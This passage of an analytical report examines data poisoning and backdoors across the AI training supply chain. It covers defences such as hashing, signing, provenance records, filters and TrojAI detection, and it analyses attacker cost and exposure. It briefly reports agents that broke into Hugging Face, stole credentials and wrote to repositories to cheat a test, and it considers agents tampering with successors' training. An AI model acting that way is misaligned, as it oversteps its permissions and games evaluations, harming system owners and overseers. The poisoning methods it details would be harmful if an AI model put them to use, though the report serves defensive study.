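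For CC-3M, the team did have original files, downloaded in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online.

A perceptual hash tolerates more changes to a picture, because it gives similar values for pictures that look alike. The COYO-700M dataset includes these hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

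A developer might get a better trade-off by using the team's test for past attacks as a filter, and accepting changed images from domains that still had their original owners. This would keep most resized photographs but would miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying it.

### Giving moderators time to repair a snapshot

Hashes don't protect against a bad edit in a Wikipedia snapshot, because everyone receives the same copy with the edit already in it. The curator has to keep the edit out of the snapshot, and Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to do this.

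Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't predict when the copying would reach a particular article. If volunteers take Δ hours on average to undo a bad edit and the copying lasts T hours, the estimated share of attacked articles that escape is

1 − Δ/T

With Δ = 2.5 and T = 24, this is about 90%. The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% success rate the team estimated for attackers under the existing procedure, but the 6.5% is deliberately low because it assumes imprecise timing. An attacker who predicted the moment more precisely could do far better. Random order makes such predictions useless, so 10% is closer to a ceiling, at least for someone who edits each article only once. An attacker with many accounts could keep putting the edit back.

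Wikipedia could also hold each copied article for a while and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. For an attacker who edits an article five minutes before the copy, a one-day hold would cut the share of edits that survive from 50% to 10%. Getting 250 poisoned articles into the snapshot would then take about 2,500 edits instead of 500. Wikipedia would have to accept corrections only from trusted moderators, or attackers could use the hold to delete good text.

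Both defences depend on somebody recognising the edit as bad, so a credible-looking one could outlast any practical delay.

Common Crawl has no moderators. For sources like this, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would need many sites. The Pravda network already has about 150, so a developer would have to work out which sites were independent of each other.

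### Signing the release

Someone who took over the curator's repository could replace a file and its published hash together. A digital signature prevents this. The curator signs the whole list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who alters the list can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing models. One signature covers a list of files, which can include weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets. This addresses Arif and colleagues' complaint that developers verify a model's weights but neglect the text files around them. The signature is a separate file, so a publisher doesn't have to repackage anything.

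Google (2025), which helped develop the software, wrote that users can verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers", but they can do this only if they know whose signature to expect. The format accepts self-issued certificates, so the person who uploaded the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have given it a valid signature. A user would have had to notice that the signer wasn't OpenAI. The verification command for Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to online identities, helps by requiring the user to name the expected signer.

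Signing can also protect against stolen access tokens, as long as the stolen token lets the thief upload models but not sign them. Automatic signing could weaken this protection. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models during upload. If such a system signs anything uploaded through an account, an attacker with a stolen upload token would get a valid signature too.

A signature also stops applying when someone makes a legitimate change to a model, such as compressing it or converting it to another format, because the files' hashes change. Whoever made the new version can sign it, but that signature identifies only who made it and doesn't show that the new version is faithful to the original.

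A signature also does not stop a dishonest curator, or someone who has stolen the curator's key, from signing one version of a dataset for most people and a poisoned version for a single customer. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what each curator has released, similar to the logs that record website security certificates. Customers could then check that they had all received the same data.

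Software for signing models is fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These announcements show that a large publisher can sign everything it releases, but they don't report what share of downloaded models is signed or how many users check the signatures. Most of the download scripts for FaceScrub and PubFig didn't check the available hashes, and signatures could easily go unchecked too.

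### Recording each transformation

The company now strips the menus from the curator's pages, removes duplicates and has a model rewrite some of the text. Every change alters the hashes, so the curator's signature no longer covers the data. The company needs its own record to connect the text it trains on with the text it downloaded.

If D₀ is the downloaded dataset and T_k is the program that carries out step k, then

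D_k = T_k(D_{k−1})

For each step, the company records the hashes of the input and output, the exact version of the program and who ran it. If somebody adds 250 documents between two steps, the hash at the end of one won't match the hash at the start of the next. If somebody adds them during a step, an auditor who reruns the recorded program on the recorded input will get a different output. This check works for a program that always produces the same output from the same input, such as one that removes exact duplicates. A model that rewrites pages may choose different words each time, so the auditor might have to rely on the company's stored copy of the output.

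An insider who can alter the data shouldn't be able to alter the record too. *AI Data Security* (2025), from NSA, CISA, the FBI and international partners, recommends a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, in which whoever revises the data signs the revision. The guidance covers fine-tuning data and human feedback as well as larger datasets, and treats even a cropped or resized picture as a new entry. It acknowledges that companies sometimes need to delete old material, which is awkward in a ledger designed to keep everything. A company could delete the file but keep its hash and an explanation.

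Banerjee and Aarne would add storage that nobody can overwrite, a requirement that several people approve each change, and regular checks of the stored data against its hashes. These checks would help if attackers stole storage keys, as they did through LiteLLM, because the company would detect any later change to the files before training on them.

An attacker can also change what a model learns without editing any data, by altering the share of training text that developers chose to draw from each source. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives an example in which 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Raising the forums' share to 20% would make the model see each forum post, including any that are poisoned, about four times as often. The paper recommends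 keeping a cryptographically protected record of these proportions.

Even a complete record of the stored data misses samples that exist only during training, like those in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

### Signing checkpoints

An auditor can't use the data's hashes to check the weights that come out of training, so the weights need their own signature. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing each checkpoint and verifying it before using it in the next stage. If someone with access to the storage replaces the checkpoint with a poisoned copy, the signature check will fail. But if the data was poisoned before training, the company will sign a poisoned checkpoint, and it will pass the check.

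Checks are harder during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne explain, the weights change with every update, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. They consider saving the weights after each update, along with the data and settings that produced it, but expect storage to become a bottleneck. A rough calculation supports this concern. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 13 billion weights takes 26 gigabytes, so keeping a copy after each of 60,000 updates would take about 1.6 petabytes, not counting the data and settings.

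An auditor might be able to expose samples that malicious code had added in memory if training gave exactly the same result every time, which ordinary training does not. The auditor could start from one signed checkpoint, repeat part of the run with the recorded data and clean software, and compare the result with the next signed checkpoint. This would be expensive, since the auditor would have to pay for that part of training again.

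### Listing the components

A bill of materials lists everything that went into a model, including datasets, the base model, adapters, the tokenizer and software packages, preferably with a version and a hash for each. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants it to give the origins, token counts and processing steps of the data, including data used for fine-tuning and testing. A customer can't confirm from the weights that the list is complete or accurate.

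The list is most useful when something goes wrong. After PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM, a company with an up-to-date list could have checked whether it had installed one. If a base model turns out to have a backdoor, a company can use the list to find which of its products inherited the model's weights.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for ordinary software, reduces the need to trust the supplier. Under SLSA, the build system issues a statement of which source code it used and how it built the program, and at the higher levels it signs the statement so that a developer can't easily forge one. A training service could do the same for a checkpoint, listing the hashes of the datasets and code it loaded. This would make it harder for a publisher to lie about a model's history. The statement would be weaker evidence than it is for ordinary software,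 where an investigator can often check it by rebuilding the program and getting an identical file.

The government guidance also calls for base-model developers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer could truthfully certify this without ever having looked for compromised data.

### When the poison has a valid signature

Suppose an attacker posts an unsafe answer on a programming forum before the curator's crawler arrives. The curator hashes the page with the answer on it and signs the dataset. The company verifies the signature, records every cleaning step, trains the model and signs the checkpoint. Every check succeeds even though the model has learned from the poisoned data, because a valid signature on that data proves only who signed it.

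This problem is even bigger with data vendors. If a vendor's expert deliberately writes unsafe examples, an accurate record will show that a qualified expert wrote them, which may make a reviewer trust the examples more.

The government guidance describes a similar limit for content credentials, which attach a signed history to a picture or other media file. The history can help someone judge whether the file is authentic, but it can't prove that what the file shows is true. The guidance also advises using only authoritative sources "to the extent possible". That is practical for a few thousand example answers but not for trillions of tokens of web text.

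Good records help the company trace related samples once somebody has found a bad one. But the company has to examine the data or the model to find the first bad sample.

### Filtering the content

A content filter scores each document and removes those that look harmful. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much this would help for a hypothetical model with five trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of training text. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of about 1,150 tokens each, or 287,000 tokens, are enough to create a backdoor. If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training text.

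They conclude that even extremely accurate filters would let through enough poison to change a model. But their calculation applies the 250-document result to a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the original experiments. The tiny percentage also makes the attack look easier than it would be, because the filter raises the number of documents an attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. That is a serious obstacle for someone posting comments, but a smaller one for a publisher with its own websites, such as the Pravda network.

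The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes a good document. 100 trillion tokens is about 87 billion documents of 1,150 tokens each, so a filter that wrongly removed 1% of them would discard around 870 million. A less strict filter would discard fewer good documents but let more poison through.

A filter that scores well against ordinary poisoned data may still miss samples designed to evade it. Some poisoned data has passed filters even when researchers set the filters to look for it.

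Banerjee and Aarne think it may be more practical for the defender to choose a harmful behaviour and search only for samples that could teach it. For example, the company could run security checkers over all the code in its training data and have engineers read whatever fails. This might find the unsafe function from the forum, but would be less likely to find an attack that taught the assistant to run a dangerous command only in certain circumstances.

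An insider could also attack the filter itself, by replacing it with a less accurate version or poisoning its training examples. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad samples in the data and checking that the filter removes them. A filter that fails this test is broken or sabotaged, but one that passes may still miss other kinds of poison.

### Trying the data on a small model

Before training the real model, the company could train a small one on the same data. This tests what a model learns from the data, so it might reveal poison that a filter would miss. The experiments on poison counts and model size suggest when this might work, though they didn't test it as a defence.

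Pre-training data is hard to test with a small trial model, because such a model normally trains on only a sample of the data. In the 250-document experiments, the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. A trial model with 600 million weights, trained at the same ratio of tokens to weights, would use 12 billion of them, or 4.6%. If the full set contained 250 poisoned documents, about 12 would be in the trial model's sample. Even 100 documents had no effect in those experiments, so the trial would almost certainly miss a backdoor that the full model could still learn.

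The small model can usually train on an entire post-training set, but it may learn less from the same poison than a larger model would, as the smallest model did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The tester also needs to set off the backdoor, and usually won't know the trigger.

Trials look more useful for behaviour that needs no trigger. One example is the company preference that Graf and colleagues planted, which small models learned roughly as well as larger ones. A developer could train one small model with a vendor's latest delivery and another without it, then ask both the same questions. A consistent difference in their answers would be a reason to inspect that delivery closely, though useful new data should also change a model's answers.

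### Inspecting the finished model

The best evidence on inspection comes from TrojAI. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of competitions in which research teams received clean and backdoored models and wrote programs to tell them apart. Testers then ran the programs on models that the teams hadn't seen.

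Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick, and works best on a small model when the tester has similar clean and backdoored models to compare it with. In large models, the signs of a backdoor are too faint for this method to detect.

In trigger inversion, a program searches for an input that makes the model misbehave and treats an unusually effective one as a possible trigger. This was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew, but it needs much more computing power. The number of possible inputs is also enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and an attacker can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

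The testers scored each program by the chance that it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect program scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best programs from four teams all scored 1. But every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the same four programs on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst program did about as well as guessing.

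Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier round gave a more encouraging result. In that round, the testers compared detection programs on question-answering models with strong and weak backdoors. The weak backdoors mostly had success scores between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the typical program's detection score fell by less than 0.05. So a weak backdoor isn't always harder to find. It is still a sensible choice for an attacker because it can take fewer poisoned samples.

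The perfect scores also reflect how closely the teams fitted their programs to each round. Reese and colleagues found that many programs were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the models. A program that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and adapting it took a lot of work. A company inspecting an unfamiliar download usually won't have hundreds of similar models on which to tune a detector.

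False alarms were another persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". A detector that flags one has found a real weakness but no evidence of tampering, so the company still doesn't know whether to distrust the supplier.

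In one test, researchers used simple classifiers called linear probes to recognise active backdoors from language models' internal activity. The probes' average score was 0.935, using the best layer for each backdoor. They scored higher when training had placed the attacker's text immediately after the trigger (0.998) than when it could appear anywhere later (0.865). But the researchers knew the triggers and could produce examples of the backdoor behaviour, which a company could do only if it had already found the backdoor.

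TrojAI didn't cover models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security challenge, and their results give little reason to rely on a clean scan of a large coding agent.

After a scan finds a backdoor, the company still has to remove it. The teams tried retraining models, removing parts of them and training new models to imitate them. Some methods made the trigger much less effective while preserving most of the model's abilities, but none could guarantee removing the backdoor completely. The company may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without the poisoned data. This requires a trustworthy checkpoint from before the poisoning and a record of which data the company used afterwards.

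## Which supply-chain points are most exposed

No company can check every input to a model equally carefully, so it has to decide which to check first. Six questions help set the order. Who can write to the input, and how much money or effort would that take? Does anyone verify the content? How many models does the input reach? How likely is the attacker's material to survive into training, and how likely is somebody to notice it?

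A single drawback can make an input useless to an attacker. Automated advertisements, for example, appear on many pages, but almost none of their text would reach a training set.

The letters in the table show the basis for each answer: M for a measurement or a calculation from measurements, E for an experiment, I for a real incident, and J for a judgement. Most of the incidents involved theft or malware rather than poisoning.

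| Input | Who can write | Cost | Content checks | Reach | Survival into training | Chance of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address-list datasets | Buyers of expired domains (M) | At most $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2023 (M) | Optional hashes on some lists (M) | Over 800 downloads in six months (M) | High without a hash check (J) | Low, since many images change innocently (J) |
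| Snapshots of Wikipedia and the web | Anyone who can edit, comment or publish (M) | About 3,850 edits or 6,300 comments for 250 documents (M) | Volunteers on Wikipedia, none at Common Crawl (M) | Very wide (M) | 6.5% of edits reach the snapshot; 4% of comments pass extraction and filters (M) | Fair on Wikipedia, low elsewhere (J) |
| Public code | Anyone with an account (J) | Close to nothing (J) | Each project's own maintainers (J) | Most coding models (J) | Unknown (J) | Low for subtle flaws (J) |
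| Repository datasets | Any uploader, or anyone with a stolen token (I) | A search for exposed tokens (M) | Malware scans, little else (J) | Up to hundreds of thousands of downloads a month (M) | High if users take the latest version (J) | Fair, since each change leaves a record (J) |
| Downloaded models and adapters | Any uploader (I) | Edits to a few neurons (E) | Malware scans, little else (J) | 2,428 downloads of five malicious models (I) | Complete on arrival, variable after fine-tuning (E) | Low if the trigger is rare (E) |
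| Data vendors | Contractors, or intruders at the vendor (J) | A job application or a stolen credential (J) | Vendor and customer, to an unknown standard (J) | Several large developers at once (J) | High (J) | Fair for crude samples (J) |
| User feedback | Any user, if the developer trains on ratings (J) | About 100 ratings in a simulation (E) | Unknown (J) | One developer's models (J) | Depends on the training method (E) | Fair for repeated prompts (J) |
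| Training software | Anyone with a maintainer's credentials (I) | A break-in at another tool (I) | 5 of 30 students tried to inspect the code (E) | Thousands of companies (I) | Complete, since the code runs during training (E) | 40 minutes for LiteLLM (I), far longer for subtle code (J) |
| Insiders | Staff who handle data or weights (I) | The risk of dismissal and prosecution (J) | Depends on who must approve changes (J) | One developer and all its customers (J) | High (J) | Low without protected records (J) |

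The number of attempts an attacker needs for each sample that gets through is one divided by the survival rate. This is about 15 for Wikipedia edits, about 25 for comments on pages that accept them, and close to one for a contractor whose customer keeps nearly everything.

For an outsider, the most attractive target is probably a popular dataset or model that developers download by name from a public repository. An attacker with one stolen access token could reach thousands of users, and would lose much less of the poisoned material before training than one who planted it in web comments. Datasets distributed as lists of web addresses may have been just as exposed in 2022, when anyone could buy expired domains cheaply and fewer lists had usable hashes for checking the downloaded files.

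Every answer about public code rests on judgement. Graf and colleagues tracked comments through a pipeline for web text, but there seems to be no equivalent study for code files, which may go through different filters and exist in hundreds of copies. This gap is awkward for the company with the coding assistant because public code is so close to its product.

Assessing each input separately can also make developers overconfident. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a "single-attacker illusion", in which attackers at different stages of post-training each seem to have a negligible effect when tested alone, but the whole pipeline is more vulnerable than those tests suggest. For example, poisoned ratings and a few bad vendor samples might each do little harm separately but more when combined.

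### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) measured exposure in The Pile, a public collection of training text that many developers have used. They searched it for mentions of 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that they found over 14 million references, in about 4.5% of the documents.

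The researchers then sorted The Pile's sources by whether anyone vets their content. Editors and reviewers read a journal paper before it is published, but a page in Common Crawl may have been read only by its author. About 27% of the medical references were in unvetted sources, mostly Common Crawl. This figure measures where an attacker could have added text, not how much of that text would have passed the filters. Vetted sources can also be wrong, since the medical literature still contains treatments that doctors have abandoned.

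The team had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* reports that it produced 150,000 within 24 hours. The researchers put false articles into copies of The Pile and trained new models on those copies. NYU Langone, where the team works, writes that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but this must be a mistake, because outsiders can't alter the data those models trained on.

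TechSpot reports that in the first copies of the training data, false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The resulting models made more false claims about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content about medical subjects that the team hadn't targeted, so a developer who found the false articles would have to retest the model on other topics too.

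The researchers then tested a smaller dose, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. They needed 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, a model that would have given 100 harmful answers gave about 105. That is a real effect, but much smaller than Tangermann's statement that "the entire thing falls apart" suggests. TechSpot reports that at this dose, 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of answers contained incorrect information. Without the rate for a clean model, that figure doesn't show how many of the errors the poison caused.

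The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests. Changing the prompts and training the models further on instructions did not repair them. The team had more success with a program that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. A hospital could use such a program without knowing where the poison came from, but the company with the coding assistant has no comparable list of correct programs.

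Alber and colleagues estimate that the same attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assume the poisoned share of the training data stays at 0.001%. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, the attacker might need far fewer articles.

Either way, the price covers only the writing. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on random pages, getting 2,000 documents into training would take about 1.5 million attempts, and few comment sections would accept an entire article. An attacker with their own websites would do better. According to NYU Langone, the team showed that someone could hide a false article in a page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but a crawler might collect it. The hidden text would still have to survive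 extraction and filtering, which removed about 96% of the comments Graf and colleagues inserted.

### Easy to reach or easy to control

Anyone can publish text that might enter pre-training data, but Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control what survives filtering or what the model learns from it. They consider post-training data harder to reach, since most of it is private, but they think poisoning it is more likely to work, since an insider can study the filters and write samples to evade them.

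Outsiders have little control over which samples reach training, but they probably have more control over what the model learns than that suggests. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the developer's post-training. They tested poison that imitated conversations with an agent and poison made up of ordinary documents that described the behaviour the attacker wanted as a technical fact. After clean post-training, the ordinary documents had the stronger effect in most of the tests. So the attacker doesn't have to guess how the finished agent's instructions will be formatted, and a filter that looks for odd conversations in web text would miss the more effective poison.

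Outsiders can also study some filters. The attacker that Graf and colleagues describe runs publicly released filtering software while writing the poison, though a developer's private filters may behave differently. The attacker has some room to improve the pass rate, because 5.5% of the extracted pages with inserted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. An attacker who only matched the original comments' pass rate would need about 4,800 comments to get 250 into training, rather than 6,300.

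Post-training data is also easier for outsiders to reach than Banerjee and Aarne suggest, because contractors write some of it and criminals got inside a vendor in the Mercor breach. User feedback is even easier to reach but gives attackers much less control, as the mixed results of Hillel and colleagues' simulation showed.

Post-training includes some of the strongest and some of the weakest positions for an attacker. An attacker's strength seems to depend more on what they can write than on the stage of training.

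It is also hard to say how much more effective poison is in post-training than in pre-training. Souly and colleagues needed about 30 samples to plant a backdoor in one fine-tuning test and 250 documents to plant one in pre-training, but the two backdoors did different things. The attack in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 fine-tuning samples. A fair comparison would plant the same behaviour in the same model at both stages.

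Banerjee and Aarne point out that simple post-training attacks leave the trigger in the data as plain text, where a reviewer could find it. But they also cite work on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from its training examples. Neither has to appear in the data, so a reviewer who read every sample might still find nothing wrong.

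The paper's opening scenario combines the two routes. Spies break into an AI company, learn how its filters work, and then fill public code projects with poisoned data designed to pass them. The spies never change the company's own data, so a developer that protects its datasets from changes but lets many people read the filtering code would still be open to this attack.

### How the answer changes with the attacker

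Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. They can pay for long operations, recruit employees and break into well-defended companies. They could also use agents inside the companies that buy the model to place a trigger in those companies' files. But a state that gets caught risks retaliation, and it may not want to use a rare software vulnerability on an attack whose result it won't see for months. Vendors look attractive because a contractor with a false identity needs no such vulnerability.

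Insiders already have access, so they mostly have to worry about getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne are especially concerned about executives, who can override security rules and give a business reason for unusual requests. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the data and weights every day. In at least one public case, ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's model. There is no sign that the intern tried to plant a backdoor.

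Criminals usually have quicker ways to make money than poisoning a model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine one who biases a model that investors use, buys shares and waits for the model to recommend them. The scheme depends on investors following the model's advice at the right time, and regulators might notice the trades. A backdoor in a coding agent could pay better, since an agent that runs the attacker's commands could let the attacker hold many companies' computers to ransom. But the attacker would have to wait for a developer to train and release the agent, while malware in a model file runs as soon as somebody opens the file.

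Activists who object to AI in general may not care which model they damage, so the cheap public routes suit them even though the attacker can't choose the victim. But crude nonsense is among the easiest poison to filter out, and a model that gets noticeably worse will probably fail its developer's tests. An activist who wants chatbots to repeat a particular claim is more likely to succeed, especially on a subject that few other people write about. Banerjee and Aarne don't discuss activists, but they expect terrorist groups to use the same simple methods because those groups lack money and skill.

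Banerjee and Aarne also consider AI agents that tamper with the training of their successors. They judged that models at the time probably lacked the ability. That judgement looks less certain since July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face, stole credentials and wrote to repositories without anyone telling them to. Those agents were trying to cheat on a test, so the incident is evidence of what agents can do, but not of whether they would try to poison a model.

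### A frontier laboratory and a small firm

A frontier laboratory, which trains the most advanced models, collects huge amounts of web text, buys examples from vendors and may train on data from millions of users. It rarely needs checkpoints from unknown sources, so its most exposed inputs are likely to be vendor data and its own staff's access, followed by public text. It can afford private filters and security teams, but a state attacker would choose it as a target because one poisoned model could reach customers everywhere.

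A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model has almost the reverse exposure. Its own few thousand examples may be safe, since a handful of employees wrote them and can read them all. Its main risks are the checkpoint, any adapters, and the training software. It also inherits the effects of any poisoned data the original developer trained on. Reese and colleagues explain that the TrojAI programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations in this position often can't see the original data. Their results suggest that the firm can't rely on inspecting the model either.

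An attacker can reach the small firm without targeting it, because poisoning a popular model affects everyone who downloads it. The firm can reduce the risk by downloading from the original publisher and pinning the version. It should also keep the previous model so that it can roll back. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists the lack of a way to roll back among the common weaknesses in deployed systems.

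The firm can also limit the damage a poisoned model could do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend "AI control", which means using a model while assuming it may be compromised. For a coding agent, this could mean running it on an isolated machine with access only to the files it needs, and having people or software monitor its commands. If the machine can't reach unknown internet addresses, a command to download the attacker's program will fail, even though the backdoor is still in the weights. Isolation won't stop the agent from writing subtly unsafe code, so the firm has to review the agent's code as it would a stranger's.

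Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's output. A small firm could do the same, but it would have to check where the models came from, because two products with different names may share a base model and could then share any backdoor in it.

### Why confirmed cases are scarce

Sceptics can point out that no public case clearly shows an outsider deliberately poisoning a widely used language model and harming its users. However, researchers have bought expired domains that datasets still listed, found hundreds of exposed tokens and taken over abandoned account names, and attackers have broken into Hugging Face and Mercor.

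Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are already happening, but their example is the unproven claim about DeepSeek R1. Reese and colleagues also call the threat real, but illustrate it with a hypothetical attack on a network intrusion detector. Microsoft has not seen anyone use its neuron-editing method. The successful experiments mostly used small models, and many put the poison directly into the training data, so a real attack could be considerably harder than in these experiments.

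Poisoning may be rare because attackers with supply-chain access have better uses for it. The attackers behind the LiteLLM compromise stole credentials, and the people who put malicious models on Hugging Face wanted to run programs on other people's computers. Poisoning takes months to have any effect, and the attacker usually can't test it on the target model. This explanation fits criminals well but is less convincing for states, which can wait and may value one reliable backdoor more than stolen data.

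Poor detection could also explain the shortage. A company learns about a theft when its files appear online, but a good backdoor shows no sign until someone uses the trigger. Even then, an unsafe function written by a poisoned assistant looks like a programming mistake. Ordinary tests missed the poison in experiments by Alber and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

How much the silence proves depends on how often an attack would become public. If n attacks have taken place and each has an independent chance q of coming to light, the chance that we would have heard of none is

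(1 − q)ⁿ

With ten attacks and q at 50%, the chance of seeing no confirmed cases is about 0.1%, so their absence would be strong evidence that fewer than ten attacks have happened. With q at 5%, the chance is about 60%, and the absence would be very weak evidence of that. Nobody knows the real value of q, and it must vary with the kind of attack. Crude sabotage and obvious political bias would probably be noticed, so the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that they seldom succeed, but much weaker evidence that backdoors with rare triggers seldom do.

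The most likely explanation combines three reasons: criminals have had access but preferred to steal, most of the poisoned data that outsiders publish never reaches training, and a few careful attacks by states or insiders could have gone unnoticed. Criminals' preference could change quickly if companies give coding agents more access to valuable systems, because a backdoor would then be worth more.

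To help settle the question, Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models and intelligence agencies test the developers' defences. They also propose that it set up a centre where developers and national security agencies could share threat information. The exercises could give a rough estimate of q, since the organisers would know how many attacks had succeeded and could count how many the developer noticed.
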